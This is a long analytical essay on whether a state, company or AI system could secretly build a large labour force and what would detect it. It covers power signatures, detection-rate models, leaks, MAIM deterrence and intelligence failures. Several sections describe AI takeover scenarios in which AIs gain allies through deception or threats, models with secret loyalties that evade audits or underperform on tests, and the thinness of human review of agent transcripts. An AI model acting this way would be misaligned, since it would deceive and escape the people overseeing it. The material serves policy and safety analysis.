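# Could a powerful actor secretly build a large labour force, and what would detect it?

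## What a hidden labour force is and what it means to detect one

A hidden labour force is a large group of people, robots or AI agents working for one actor, who conceals its existence, size or purpose from those who would object. States have built such forces out of people before, usually to make weapons. Software now does a growing share of the work that used to need people, and anyone who has the software can copy it. This revives the question of whether someone could secretly build an enormous workforce, and whether those with reason to object would find out in time to act.

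### Workers and actors

The kind of worker matters mostly because each kind has different needs. People need wages, food, housing and an explanation for their families, and they can reveal the operation to others. Robots don't pose that risk, but they take up space and someone has to build them from motors, batteries and metal. An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out tasks with little supervision. An AI workforce is many agents working for one actor at the same time.

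In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines such a workforce as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would consist of millions of copies of one model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate jobs or together. The copies would have no bodies, but they could operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. This is a forecast, and Amodei says AI this capable could be one or two years away or much further off.

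AI agents run on specialised chips, so the number that can work at once depends on how many chips their owner has, which model they use and how fast it runs. The chips draw electricity while the agents work and turn it into heat, so somebody has to supply the power and remove the heat.

Because chips differ widely, researchers count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. In its *AI Chip Sales* data, the research group Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's, so a chip with twice the H100's peak counts as two. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the capacity sold worldwide at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. This capacity needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global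 AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The total has since grown. Epoch AI later estimated that Broadcom's shipments of one family of chips, the TPU, came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A count of H100-equivalents gives only a rough estimate of the size of an AI workforce, because it compares chips by peak arithmetic. How fast a chip runs an agent also depends on its memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for running models that takes both into account.

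The actor behind the force may be a state, a company, a small group inside either one that uses the institution's people and machines for its own ends, or an AI system acting on its own. In *AI-enabled coups*, the research organisation Forethought considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to seize power with AI, and all of them would start from inside an institution. Amodei treats AI that pursues its own aims as a separate danger from AI that a dictator or a company has built and controls. This distinction matters for detection because a company that runs a secret AI workforce knows about it, and an investigator can question its staff or seize its records. If the AI is acting on its own, it is deceiving the company too.

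### What the actor hides, and from whom

In the extreme case, an actor hides a labour force's very existence, but an actor can also disclose the force and lie about its size. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put their AI chips under mutual inspection. Each side knows the other has chips but worries about what the other has left undeclared. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario, estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% could support a covert project, meaning an AI development effort hidden from rival states or from the other parties to an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the same worry by listing ways to find actors who secretly continue prohibited development.

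A labour force's purpose is easier to hide than its size, at least when the same workers and machines could be used for something innocent. A data centre full of agents writing commercial software looks much the same from outside as one full of agents designing weapons. Who controls the workers can also be hidden. Forethought warns that AI models could have secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve one person or group while appearing to serve their legitimate users. Everyone might know that a ministry runs a million agents and what they are for, and still be wrong about whose orders the agents would follow in a crisis.

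Whether a labour force is hidden also depends on the audience. An actor may want to hide it from rival states, the public, or its own overseers, such as a legislature, a court, a regulator or a company's board. Success with one audience is little evidence of success with the others. For example, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed secret from the American public while Soviet intelligence had informants inside it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts the project's peak workforce at nearly 129,000 people.

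Such a force would matter because an actor normally has to get labour from other people. Forethought observes that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a working economy, and that this spreads power around. Soldiers can refuse an order, clerks can work slowly, and workers can strike or go to a newspaper. An actor with a workforce of obedient machines would avoid most of this resistance and have fewer witnesses. Some restraint would remain, at least at first, because people would still run the power stations and chip factories on which the machines depend. Forethought also wants developers to write rules under which AI systems refuse to help with a coup. This would restore some of the lost restraint, though how much depends on who can change the rules.

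### From a trace to a detection

Every large operation leaves signatures, observable traces such as heat, power use, purchases, payments or missing people. A signature helps only if it distinguishes the operation from ordinary activity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, gives the example of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. The electricity company can see that load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, steady power, so the load alone does not identify an AI site. Smaller operations also leave smaller signatures. At a hundredth of the size, the site's power draw resembles that of a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions.

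Detecting a hidden labour force means finding evidence that it exists, strong enough to act on and early enough for action to matter. An unexplained 10-megawatt load is grounds for suspicion, but it does not meet that standard. The AI Futures Project estimates that China, if it began a year before an agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing capacity "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", in a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*. Without unambiguous evidence, American analysts might be fairly sure of a violation and still be unable to persuade a president to abandon a treaty over it.

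Acting on weaker evidence leads to more false alarms, which are warnings about operations that do not exist. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method that checks a facility's power draw for signs of AI training in windows of 300 seconds. The threshold is set so that a facility doing no training triggers the test in 1% of windows. A day holds 288 windows, so such a facility would trigger the test nearly three times a day, and a single hit is very weak evidence of training. A better rule counts the hits over a fixed period and raises the alarm only when there are too many for a facility without training. When this rule was applied to 2,000 runs without training, it produced two false alarms after a day. Training runs that somebody has tried to disguise still trigger the single-window test several times as often as runs without training, so a watcher with enough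 time detects them too.

Attribution, which means establishing who is behind an operation, is a further step after detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) rightly lists ambiguous findings and attribution as separate challenges for inspectors. Suppose investigators find ten thousand unexplained AI agents running in a company's data centre. Even if the evidence that the agents exist is perfect, they could be controlled by the company's leadership, three engineers, a foreign intelligence service with stolen passwords, or only the AI model itself. Each case calls for a different response.

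"Early enough" also has to be defined as a number. The time to detection is the interval between the start of an operation and its detection, and how short it must be depends on what the operation can achieve in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, gives an illustrative model of a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. In the model, a follower that secretly resumes work one year into the pause overtakes the leader after 8.61 months. An inspectorate that needs ten months to find the breach would therefore be too late, even if it met a one-year standard.

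### The arithmetic of time to detection

Suppose that watchers find good enough evidence at a constant rate of r per year, regardless of how long the operation has already lasted. Cut each year into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice unseen is about 1 − r/n, and to stay hidden for t years the operation must get through all nt of them. As the slices become very thin, the chance of doing so approaches exp(−rt), which gives

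P(detection within t years) = 1 − exp(−rt).

With r = 0.2 the chance is about 18% after one year, 45% after three and 86% after ten. (It is 18% and not 20% in the first year because r is the average number of findings per year, and some of those would be repeat findings of an operation already exposed.) The average time to detection is 1/r, here five years. Other rates give quite different pictures:

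| Detection rate r, per year | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 1 | 63% | 95% | more than 99% |

In the row for 0.2, an actor who needs ten years to build the force has roughly one chance in seven of finishing unseen. That chance rises to better than even if the job takes three years, and to about four in five if it takes one, although the watchers are equally good in all three cases. To keep an 86% chance of detection when the build-up shrinks from ten years to three, they would have to raise r from 0.2 to about 0.67.

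However, doing ten years' buying and recruiting in one year is conspicuous and may raise r. If r rises in proportion to the speed of the build-up, rt stays the same and the concealer gains nothing by hurrying. The benefit of hurrying therefore depends largely on whether a fast build-up looks different from a slow one. It probably does for people, who have to be recruited and housed, but there may be little difference for copies of a model on chips that the actor already owns.

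Gan applies the same formula in months. The same monitoring becomes less likely to expose a secret advance in time as the window shrinks. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, and monitoring that produces 0.032 findings a month has a 32% chance of exposing a secret advance within that time. Under the payoffs Gan assumes, that is just enough to make cheating unattractive. Two years into the pause, computing capacity has grown and catching up takes only 5.74 months, so the same monitoring has about a 17% chance of exposing the advance in time.

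A constant r is a simplification. For a human workforce, the rate should rise with the number of people who know the secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled leaks by insiders. According to The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out*, his rate amounts to about four chances in a million, per person per year, that somebody gives the secret away. With 50,000 insiders, r is 0.2, as in the example above. With 50, r from leaks falls to 0.0002, and an AI workforce might need no more human insiders than that. Grimes estimated the rate from a few scandals that became public, and The Correspondent rightly doubts that anyone knows how many people are in on a given secret. The figure of four in a million therefore deserves little trust, though the dependence on headcount is easier to believe.

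Leaks are only one way an operation can be found out. If it leaves several independent traces, each enough to expose it, their detection rates add, so 0.1 from power records and 0.1 from informants make 0.2. That sum holds only for one operation of a given design, and the actor chooses the design. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at its weakest part, since a rational violator goes where the risk is lowest. (They set aside many small violations spread over several parts.) An inspectorate that watches every declared data centre day and night but rarely looks for undeclared ones should judge itself by its chance of finding an undeclared one.

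## The case that one could be built unseen

Until now, many people have known about any sizeable secret labour force. Some people argue that AI could change this. If AI agents took over the work, only a handful of people would need to know what it was for, and from outside it would look like ordinary computing. An actor could build the data centres and factories openly for a respectable purpose, then change the purpose later. That change might take months, while a court case or a new law takes years. The actor may also have authority over the officials who are supposed to look for such a labour force.

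### How many workers one actor could have

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity by weight of numbers. He leaves aside whether they would want to. He assumes that humans keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and works out what would happen.

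He takes his method from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI would need. Around 2036, he supposes, a developer trains one model that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power that trained the model could therefore run copies of it for

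10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, reserves included, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow from there, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine.

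The number of copies depends only on the ratio of the computing used to train the model to the computing needed to run each copy. If a copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, although he says her central assumptions would give a larger workforce overall.

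Running Karnofsky's 300 million copies at once would take about 3 × 10²² operations a second. Forethought assumes that an H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and delivers about 40% of that in practice. The workforce would therefore need about 40 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what chipmakers had sold worldwide by January 2026. At the same power per unit, it would draw over 25 gigawatts. Chips will be more efficient by 2036, but nobody could assemble that much computing unnoticed, and Karnofsky doesn't suppose that anyone would try. In his main scenario, companies run the copies for profit, everyone knows the copies exist, and the AIs hide only their intentions.

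Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reaches similar numbers by counting chips. It starts from a forecast that the largest AI company will have 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, and divides their computing power by estimates of the human brain's, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. This gives a very loose estimate of between one million and ten billion AI copies. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee.

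The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how large a hidden workforce could be. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips, which would be about 225,000 of the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026. Those chips would support 1.8 million workers on Karnofsky's estimate of the compute each worker needs, but only 1,800 on the highest estimate of the brain's computing power.

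### Why few people would need to know

A leak is more likely when more people know, and companies are already moving work from people to AI agents for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the leading developers have disclosed about this shift. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

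People read very little of what these agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff look at around 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that humans review about one transcript in a million, or fewer. The tasks that still need people slow the work down. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. A company that wants to go faster therefore has a reason to remove the remaining people, which would also remove most of its potential witnesses. But humans still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model.

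AI workers may also keep secrets better than people do. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post, compares them with scientists on an isolated military project, who live on site, take lie-detector tests and work under constant surveillance. Such treatment is expensive and makes people less productive. An AI agent doesn't go home, and its owner can store everything it reads and writes and easily erase its memory. The post acknowledges that an owner who stores an agent's thoughts may not understand them. The stored records could also help an investigator, since a copy from one employee could be stronger evidence than the recollections of a hundred.

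AI workers would also be less likely to refuse. Forethought calls AI that openly obeys one leader "singularly loyal", and its report describes how a government could end up with such systems without anyone plotting a coup. For example, a military under pressure from a rival might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone specifying which comes first. In some circumstances the robots would then carry out an illegal order. The force would not have to be large, either. The report notes that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because other troops did not intervene.

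### Secret loyalty

An actor with secretly loyal AI could command a labour force that other people had bought, housed and powered. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "principal" for the actor that such a model secretly serves. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises their work, explains that these loyalties vary in how much judgement the model uses. In a simple case, a fixed trigger makes the model carry out one prepared act. In the most sophisticated case, the model continuously assesses its situation and does whatever it judges would help its principal.

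The evidence so far comes from cases much simpler than an AI workforce that waits for years on someone's behalf. Researchers have trained narrow secret loyalties into openly available models, and Kwon and colleagues report that these loyalties can evade "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's outputs. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4, a public product, turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a post on the forum LessWrong. xAI called the behaviour unintended.

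In Forethought's scenario, the chief executive of an AI company whose researchers are mostly AI systems orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation makes its successors loyal too, and eventually the company's models run military equipment. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also considers foreign states as a possible source of secret loyalties, and its author expects them to have insiders at the leading companies by the time AI research is automated.

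The coups report acknowledges that planting a secret loyalty today would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Detection methods will also improve, and the training data might reveal the loyalty. The threat becomes serious only if AI systems take over AI research before auditors have good tools and enough access to use them.

### Building in the open and changing the purpose later

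In Karnofsky's scenario, humans could switch off rebellious AIs' servers before the AIs act, so the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and build equipment without interference. He thinks they could get it through human allies, whom they might win over by deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment. The authorities could find it hard to recognise the property as an AI headquarters because it would legally belong to people. Alternatively, the AIs might run on a company's own machines while appearing to do useful work.

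Karnofsky calls this part of his essay speculative and offers it as a set of examples. It is weakest where it relies on human allies, because each ally is a person who can talk, and the argument began by removing such people. He makes a better point when he suggests that the headquarters might acquire enough destructive power and human allies to make people hesitate to attack it, as they would hesitate to attack many small countries today. He adds that people could see the AIs gathering resources there and still be unsure how large the threat was, so they would suspect a threat without having detected it.

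For a human actor, the openly built base could be an entire industry. Forethought imagines a company that automates its own research, then other office work, then physical work, and ends up with factories and general-purpose robots that everyone can see. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider a chief executive who secretly builds a military force from the start, but judge this "riskier and less plausible". So even people who take the danger seriously expect the labour force to be visible for most of its existence.

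Data centres fit this pattern well. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that most construction would be finished before any secret work began, and that a data centre serving customers looks very similar to one running agents for its owner. Outsiders might look for unexplained computing by comparing a company's total with what its public products need. The paper argues that this would be very hard, because they would have to know both how many people use the models and how much computing each model takes.

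### The argument from speed

Repurposing existing machines also gives watchers less time to detect the operation. At a detection rate of 0.2 a year, an operation that lasts ten years has an 86% chance of being found, compared with about 6% for one that lasts four months. The years spent on construction and buying chips add little to the risk of detection, because there is no hidden purpose to find yet.

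Four months might be enough to build a large labour force unseen if AI research speeds up sharply. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone produces three years' worth of progress at recent rates. An agent that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops gets through a month of human thinking in a day. But a complex antitrust case often takes many years, and legislation can too. A company could also delay both, since blocking a political decision is usually easier than getting one made.

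An AI that thinks quickly cannot necessarily build quickly, however. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) argues that even if progress inside the laboratories were explosive, daily life could take far longer to change, because companies must redesign how they work and people must decide when to trust the systems. A secret military force would avoid some of those delays, but it would still need parts, factories and tests. The argument from speed is therefore much stronger for an AI workforce that runs only on chips than for one that needs an army of robots.

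### Overseers who cannot see or are told not to look

Outsiders depend heavily on what AI companies choose to tell them. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies' disclosures of how much work they have handed to agents are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own measures, so the handover happens "largely outside policymakers' view". A similar worry in the forum post is that government testers could fall behind, either because they lack the best models or because they have them but fear the models would sabotage the tests.

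If one developer were far ahead of the rest, it might be the only organisation able to audit its own systems. Forethought adds that a secretly loyal model could be instructed to underperform in tests, so that outsiders underestimate it. If the actor is a head of state, the people overseeing him may be his subordinates. He could cite national security to keep the most capable systems to himself, or abuse procurement procedures to equip a personal guard.

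The Manhattan Project is a precedent for hiding a project from a legislature. According to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, it worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding. The paper predicts that the leaders of AI projects will behave similarly because they fear a public backlash, competitors and being shut down. That would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the newest systems were safe.

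### Could a company hide an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that it soon surpasses people in almost every field. Causing one would be the most consequential use of a hidden AI workforce, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* examines whether a company could do so without outsiders knowing. A company would have reasons to hide an intelligence explosion, since it would gain more from using its best models for research than from selling them, and publicity might prompt rivals to race harder, spies to steal the models or the government to take control.

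The author lists five objections. Building good models may require contact with many customers. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out anyway. Employees would leak, the computing and energy use would be hard to hide, and a company that always needs capital has reason to advertise its progress.

The post's replies to these objections vary in quality. The objection about leaks is met if AI workers really can replace most researchers. The author guesses that the cost would be $10 billion to $100 billion, and notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025. A company could also keep selling weaker models and so stay in touch with customers. But the post has no direct answer to the objection about foreign intelligence.

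The author first argued that a researcher who announced an intelligence explosion online would sound like one more person exaggerating. A commenter replied that the researcher would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own or a large volume of internal correspondence, and the author became a little more optimistic that a whistleblower could be believed. Another commenter pointed out that if only one or two companies could do this, governments would know whom to watch.

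The author considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Davidson similarly puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years in *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. That figure includes coups that use no hidden labour force.

### Rival states and the friction of politics

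Critics of Karnofsky say he leaves out how other states would react and the ordinary friction that would slow things down. They argue that other states would see one country's monopoly on human-level AI as a threat to their existence. Those states would spy on the leader and try to steal its models, and might sabotage or even attack its data centres. A manager who suddenly receives a million new workers also has to find them useful work and stop them getting in each other's way. New products have to go through trials, get past regulators and win customers. If the leader's monopoly lasts only a year or two, hundreds of millions of copies of the AI might achieve rather little.

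The best reply is that the friction is real but doesn't matter much, because AI research needs no customers and a workforce far smaller than 300 million would still be dangerous. Rivalry might even lead humans to deliberately build the protected headquarters that Karnofsky's AIs have to scheme for. A government that fears attack or theft will want guarded sites with their own power supply and a small, isolated staff, and it will have a good excuse for telling its legislature nothing.

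This reply works for an actor hiding from its own public, but much less well for one hiding from a rival, because the actor cannot defund, dismiss or command the rival's intelligence service. Rivalry also gives that service a larger budget and a stronger reason to look. However, the public cannot count on a foreign service to share what it finds. The Soviet Union, for example, kept quiet about what it learned of the Manhattan Project.

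### Which premises evidence can test

The case depends partly on Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would conspire, which a survey of data centres can't confirm or refute. The date of 2036 and the 40% estimate are forecasts. The other premises are claims about how work, machines and institutions function, and evidence can count for or against them.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
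|---|---|---|
| Few people need to know | Agents complete large projects with almost no staff | Work keeps stalling without people, or small groups leak as readily as large ones |
| The work looks ordinary | Outsiders cannot tell what a data centre is doing | Power, purchases or network traffic give the purpose away |
| The build-up outruns the response | Past operations stayed hidden for longer than a new one would need | Watchers found past operations early, or fast build-ups stand out |
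| Loyalties can stay secret | Auditors with full access miss sophisticated loyalties | Audits find them reliably |
| Overseers can be blinded or controlled | Companies and leaders decide what inspectors see | Independent bodies have access that nobody can withdraw |

An actor does not need to meet every condition in the table. A president who wants to surprise the legislature needs few insiders and weak oversight, but may not mind if a foreign satellite photographs the data centre. A government cheating on a treaty already controls its own overseers, but has to hide its chips and power supply from a rival. A chief executive with secretly loyal models may have nothing physical to hide, so whether the plan stays secret depends almost entirely on the audits.

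## The case that it would be found, and the dispute over who would notice

Some analysts expect rival states' spies to find dangerous AI projects, because the projects are so large and matter so much to those states, and because an actor cannot command a rival's intelligence service. Others agree that a large operation leaves detectable signs, but doubt that anyone will interpret them correctly and in time unless governments set up monitoring beforehand.

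### What rival states would have to see

The best-known version of the first view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, before it succeeded. Because each side knows the other would do this, neither should dare to try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

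Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without people. Hendrycks's example is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doubts that MAIM would work, quotes this example in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks thinks a recursion would probably take months, and that a rival could see and disrupt it. Such a fleet is an AI workforce, so the dispute over MAIM is partly about whether a state could hide one from its rivals.

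For MAIM to work, a state has to know where its rival's data centres are, which ones house a dangerous project rather than a public chatbot, and when that project is getting close to a recursion. After sabotaging the project, it also has to find out whether the work has actually stopped. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage commonly slowed AI projects but did not halt them.

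Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already see much of this. Intelligence services spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake, so they don't need a theory of superintelligence to start looking. The hardware costs billions of dollars and fills data centres so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. Even the sceptics Wildeford and Delaney believe China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). A service that can steal a model may also be able to read what the company's staff write about how they use it.

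Events in 2026 fit this picture up to a point. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The FBI also arrested an OpenAI employee, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room where executives discussed research and dealings with the government. In Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force cites the case as a sign of how far people will go, but does not say that a state was involved. If the charge is true, someone planted a recorder where executives might well discuss a secret AI workforce. But the device was discovered, and an attempt to listen is weak evidence that a rival learned anything.

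The argument from visible hardware also depends on how much hardware the fleet needs. On Karnofsky's estimate of the computing each worker needs, one H100-equivalent can run eight agents, so 8,000 agents would need 1,000 H100-equivalents and about a megawatt of power. On the highest estimate of the brain's computing power, the same 8,000 would need a million H100-equivalents and about a gigawatt. Agents doing AI research also need chips for their experiments. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a rival would see a site built from scratch for a recursion, but a company that already owns a million chips can run its agents without building a new site.

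### When nobody reads the signature

A signature leads to detection only if somebody collects it, understands it and convinces a person with the power to act. For example, Iskander Rehman recounts in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive samples on special paper filters in the days and weeks after the Soviet Union's secret first atomic test in 1949. Some senior American officials still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until analysts brought them more intelligence.

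This was an easier case than AI, because an atomic explosion releases material that nothing else produces, and the aircraft already carried filters to catch it. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters when the first superintelligence goes into use. He thinks that neither side's intelligence services will be able to tell exactly when AI has started improving itself in earnest, and that people may only gradually accept what has happened.

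Watchers can also miss things that nobody is hiding. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that its competitors already knew about, released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than its American rivals. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a commentary that infers from their surprise that American intelligence agencies had not followed up their initial research with a warning. That inference is reasonable but not certain, since officials may have ignored a warning.

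Arnold uses DeepSeek mainly to argue that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same hardware. The argument also applies to the size of an AI workforce. If engineers halve the computing that each agent needs, they can run twice as many agents on the same chips, and an outsider counting chips would see no change. Arnold wants intelligence services to track algorithms, model designs, ways of learning from less data, talent and energy as well. That is a lot to track across at least a dozen American developers and their Chinese counterparts. He thinks Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, though outsiders can study the models they publish openly.

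A state that collects all this still has to decide what counts as a violation. MIRI sets three conditions for a red line, the point at which a threatened response should follow. A rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, the state watching must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it is. Fully automated AI research makes a poor red line on all three counts. The step from permitted work, such as autonomous programming, to a decisive weapon could be very short. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after training it. A foreign government with only incomplete, stolen information is even less able to predict this.

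A company can also approach the line so gradually that no single step justifies a response. MIRI calls this "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, OpenAI would not reach a recursion by raising its ratio of agent to human workdays from 5.7 to ten, or to fifty, if people still did some of the research. But a foreign analyst would have trouble telling whether the last few researchers were making decisions or just watching.

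Someone may also recognise the signs of a secret project and tell nobody, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project. Under MAIM, a state would have another reason to stay silent, because covert sabotage is among the early responses and a public warning would reveal the plan.

### Missed projects and false alarms

Arnold gives an example of each kind of mistake. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. If Washington then sabotaged the project, China might retaliate against what it saw as an unprovoked attack. Or American spies might fail to notice that Chinese developers had adopted a powerful new model design. Nobody would respond, and on MAIM's own assumptions China could end up dominating the world.

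The evidence a state should demand before it attacks depends on how it compares these two outcomes. Suppose an attack on a dangerous project averts harm M, after subtracting the harm that the attack itself does, while an attack on a harmless project does harm F. If p is the probability that the project is dangerous, attacking has the better expected result when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F ÷ (F + M).

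If M and F are equal, the state should be more than 50% sure before attacking. If M is ten times F, it need only be more than about 9% sure, and at 9% about ten of every eleven attacks would hit something harmless. Leaders who think a missed project would mean permanent subjugation will put M very high, so they may attack on little more than a suspicion.

Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each side anticipates the other's reasoning, and a state attacks because it expects its rival to attack as soon as the rival suspects a breakthrough. Rehman is less sure that uncertainty always leads states to attack. It could lead them to build up their arsenals and spy more aggressively, but it could also make them hesitate to strike first, since they would not know what they were facing. Nobody has tested either prediction on AI.

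The kind of attack also matters. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes considers how Washington might disrupt a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. In the formula, F is smaller for a cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence, warns that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. That would leave only the threat of missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. F would then be higher, so a state would need better evidence, which might be harder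 to get if the same security measures kept out its spies.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* appeared in August 2026, more than a year after the MAIM proposal. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes argues in it that Washington should begin assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. If he is right that this work has yet to begin, American agencies could collect clear signatures and still have no agreed standard for acting on them.

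Other researchers would rather reduce what a state gains by attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient. An attack averts less harm if the target can recover from it, which lowers M and makes a hasty attack less attractive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Resilience might make states feel able to wait for better evidence, though it would not help them find a hidden project.

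### How MAIM's defenders reply

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that governments would grasp the stakes in time, because training AI looks normal and bombing data centres does not. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American national security analysts already understand the stakes, that we should assume Chinese analysts do too, and that spies and cyber units need little encouragement anyway. This is a good answer to the charge that nobody would be looking, but it doesn't show that the people looking would understand what they saw.

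They also have a good answer to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, including a clear view of incoming missiles, certainty about who fired them and a reliable ability to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM relies on pre-emption, so a state does not need to survive a first strike. The fear of sabotage can also deter a project even if nobody can tell who carried it out. But pre-emption makes observation more important, because a state has to act before its rival has done anything to it. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and in that case international inspectors had been visiting the declared sites for years.

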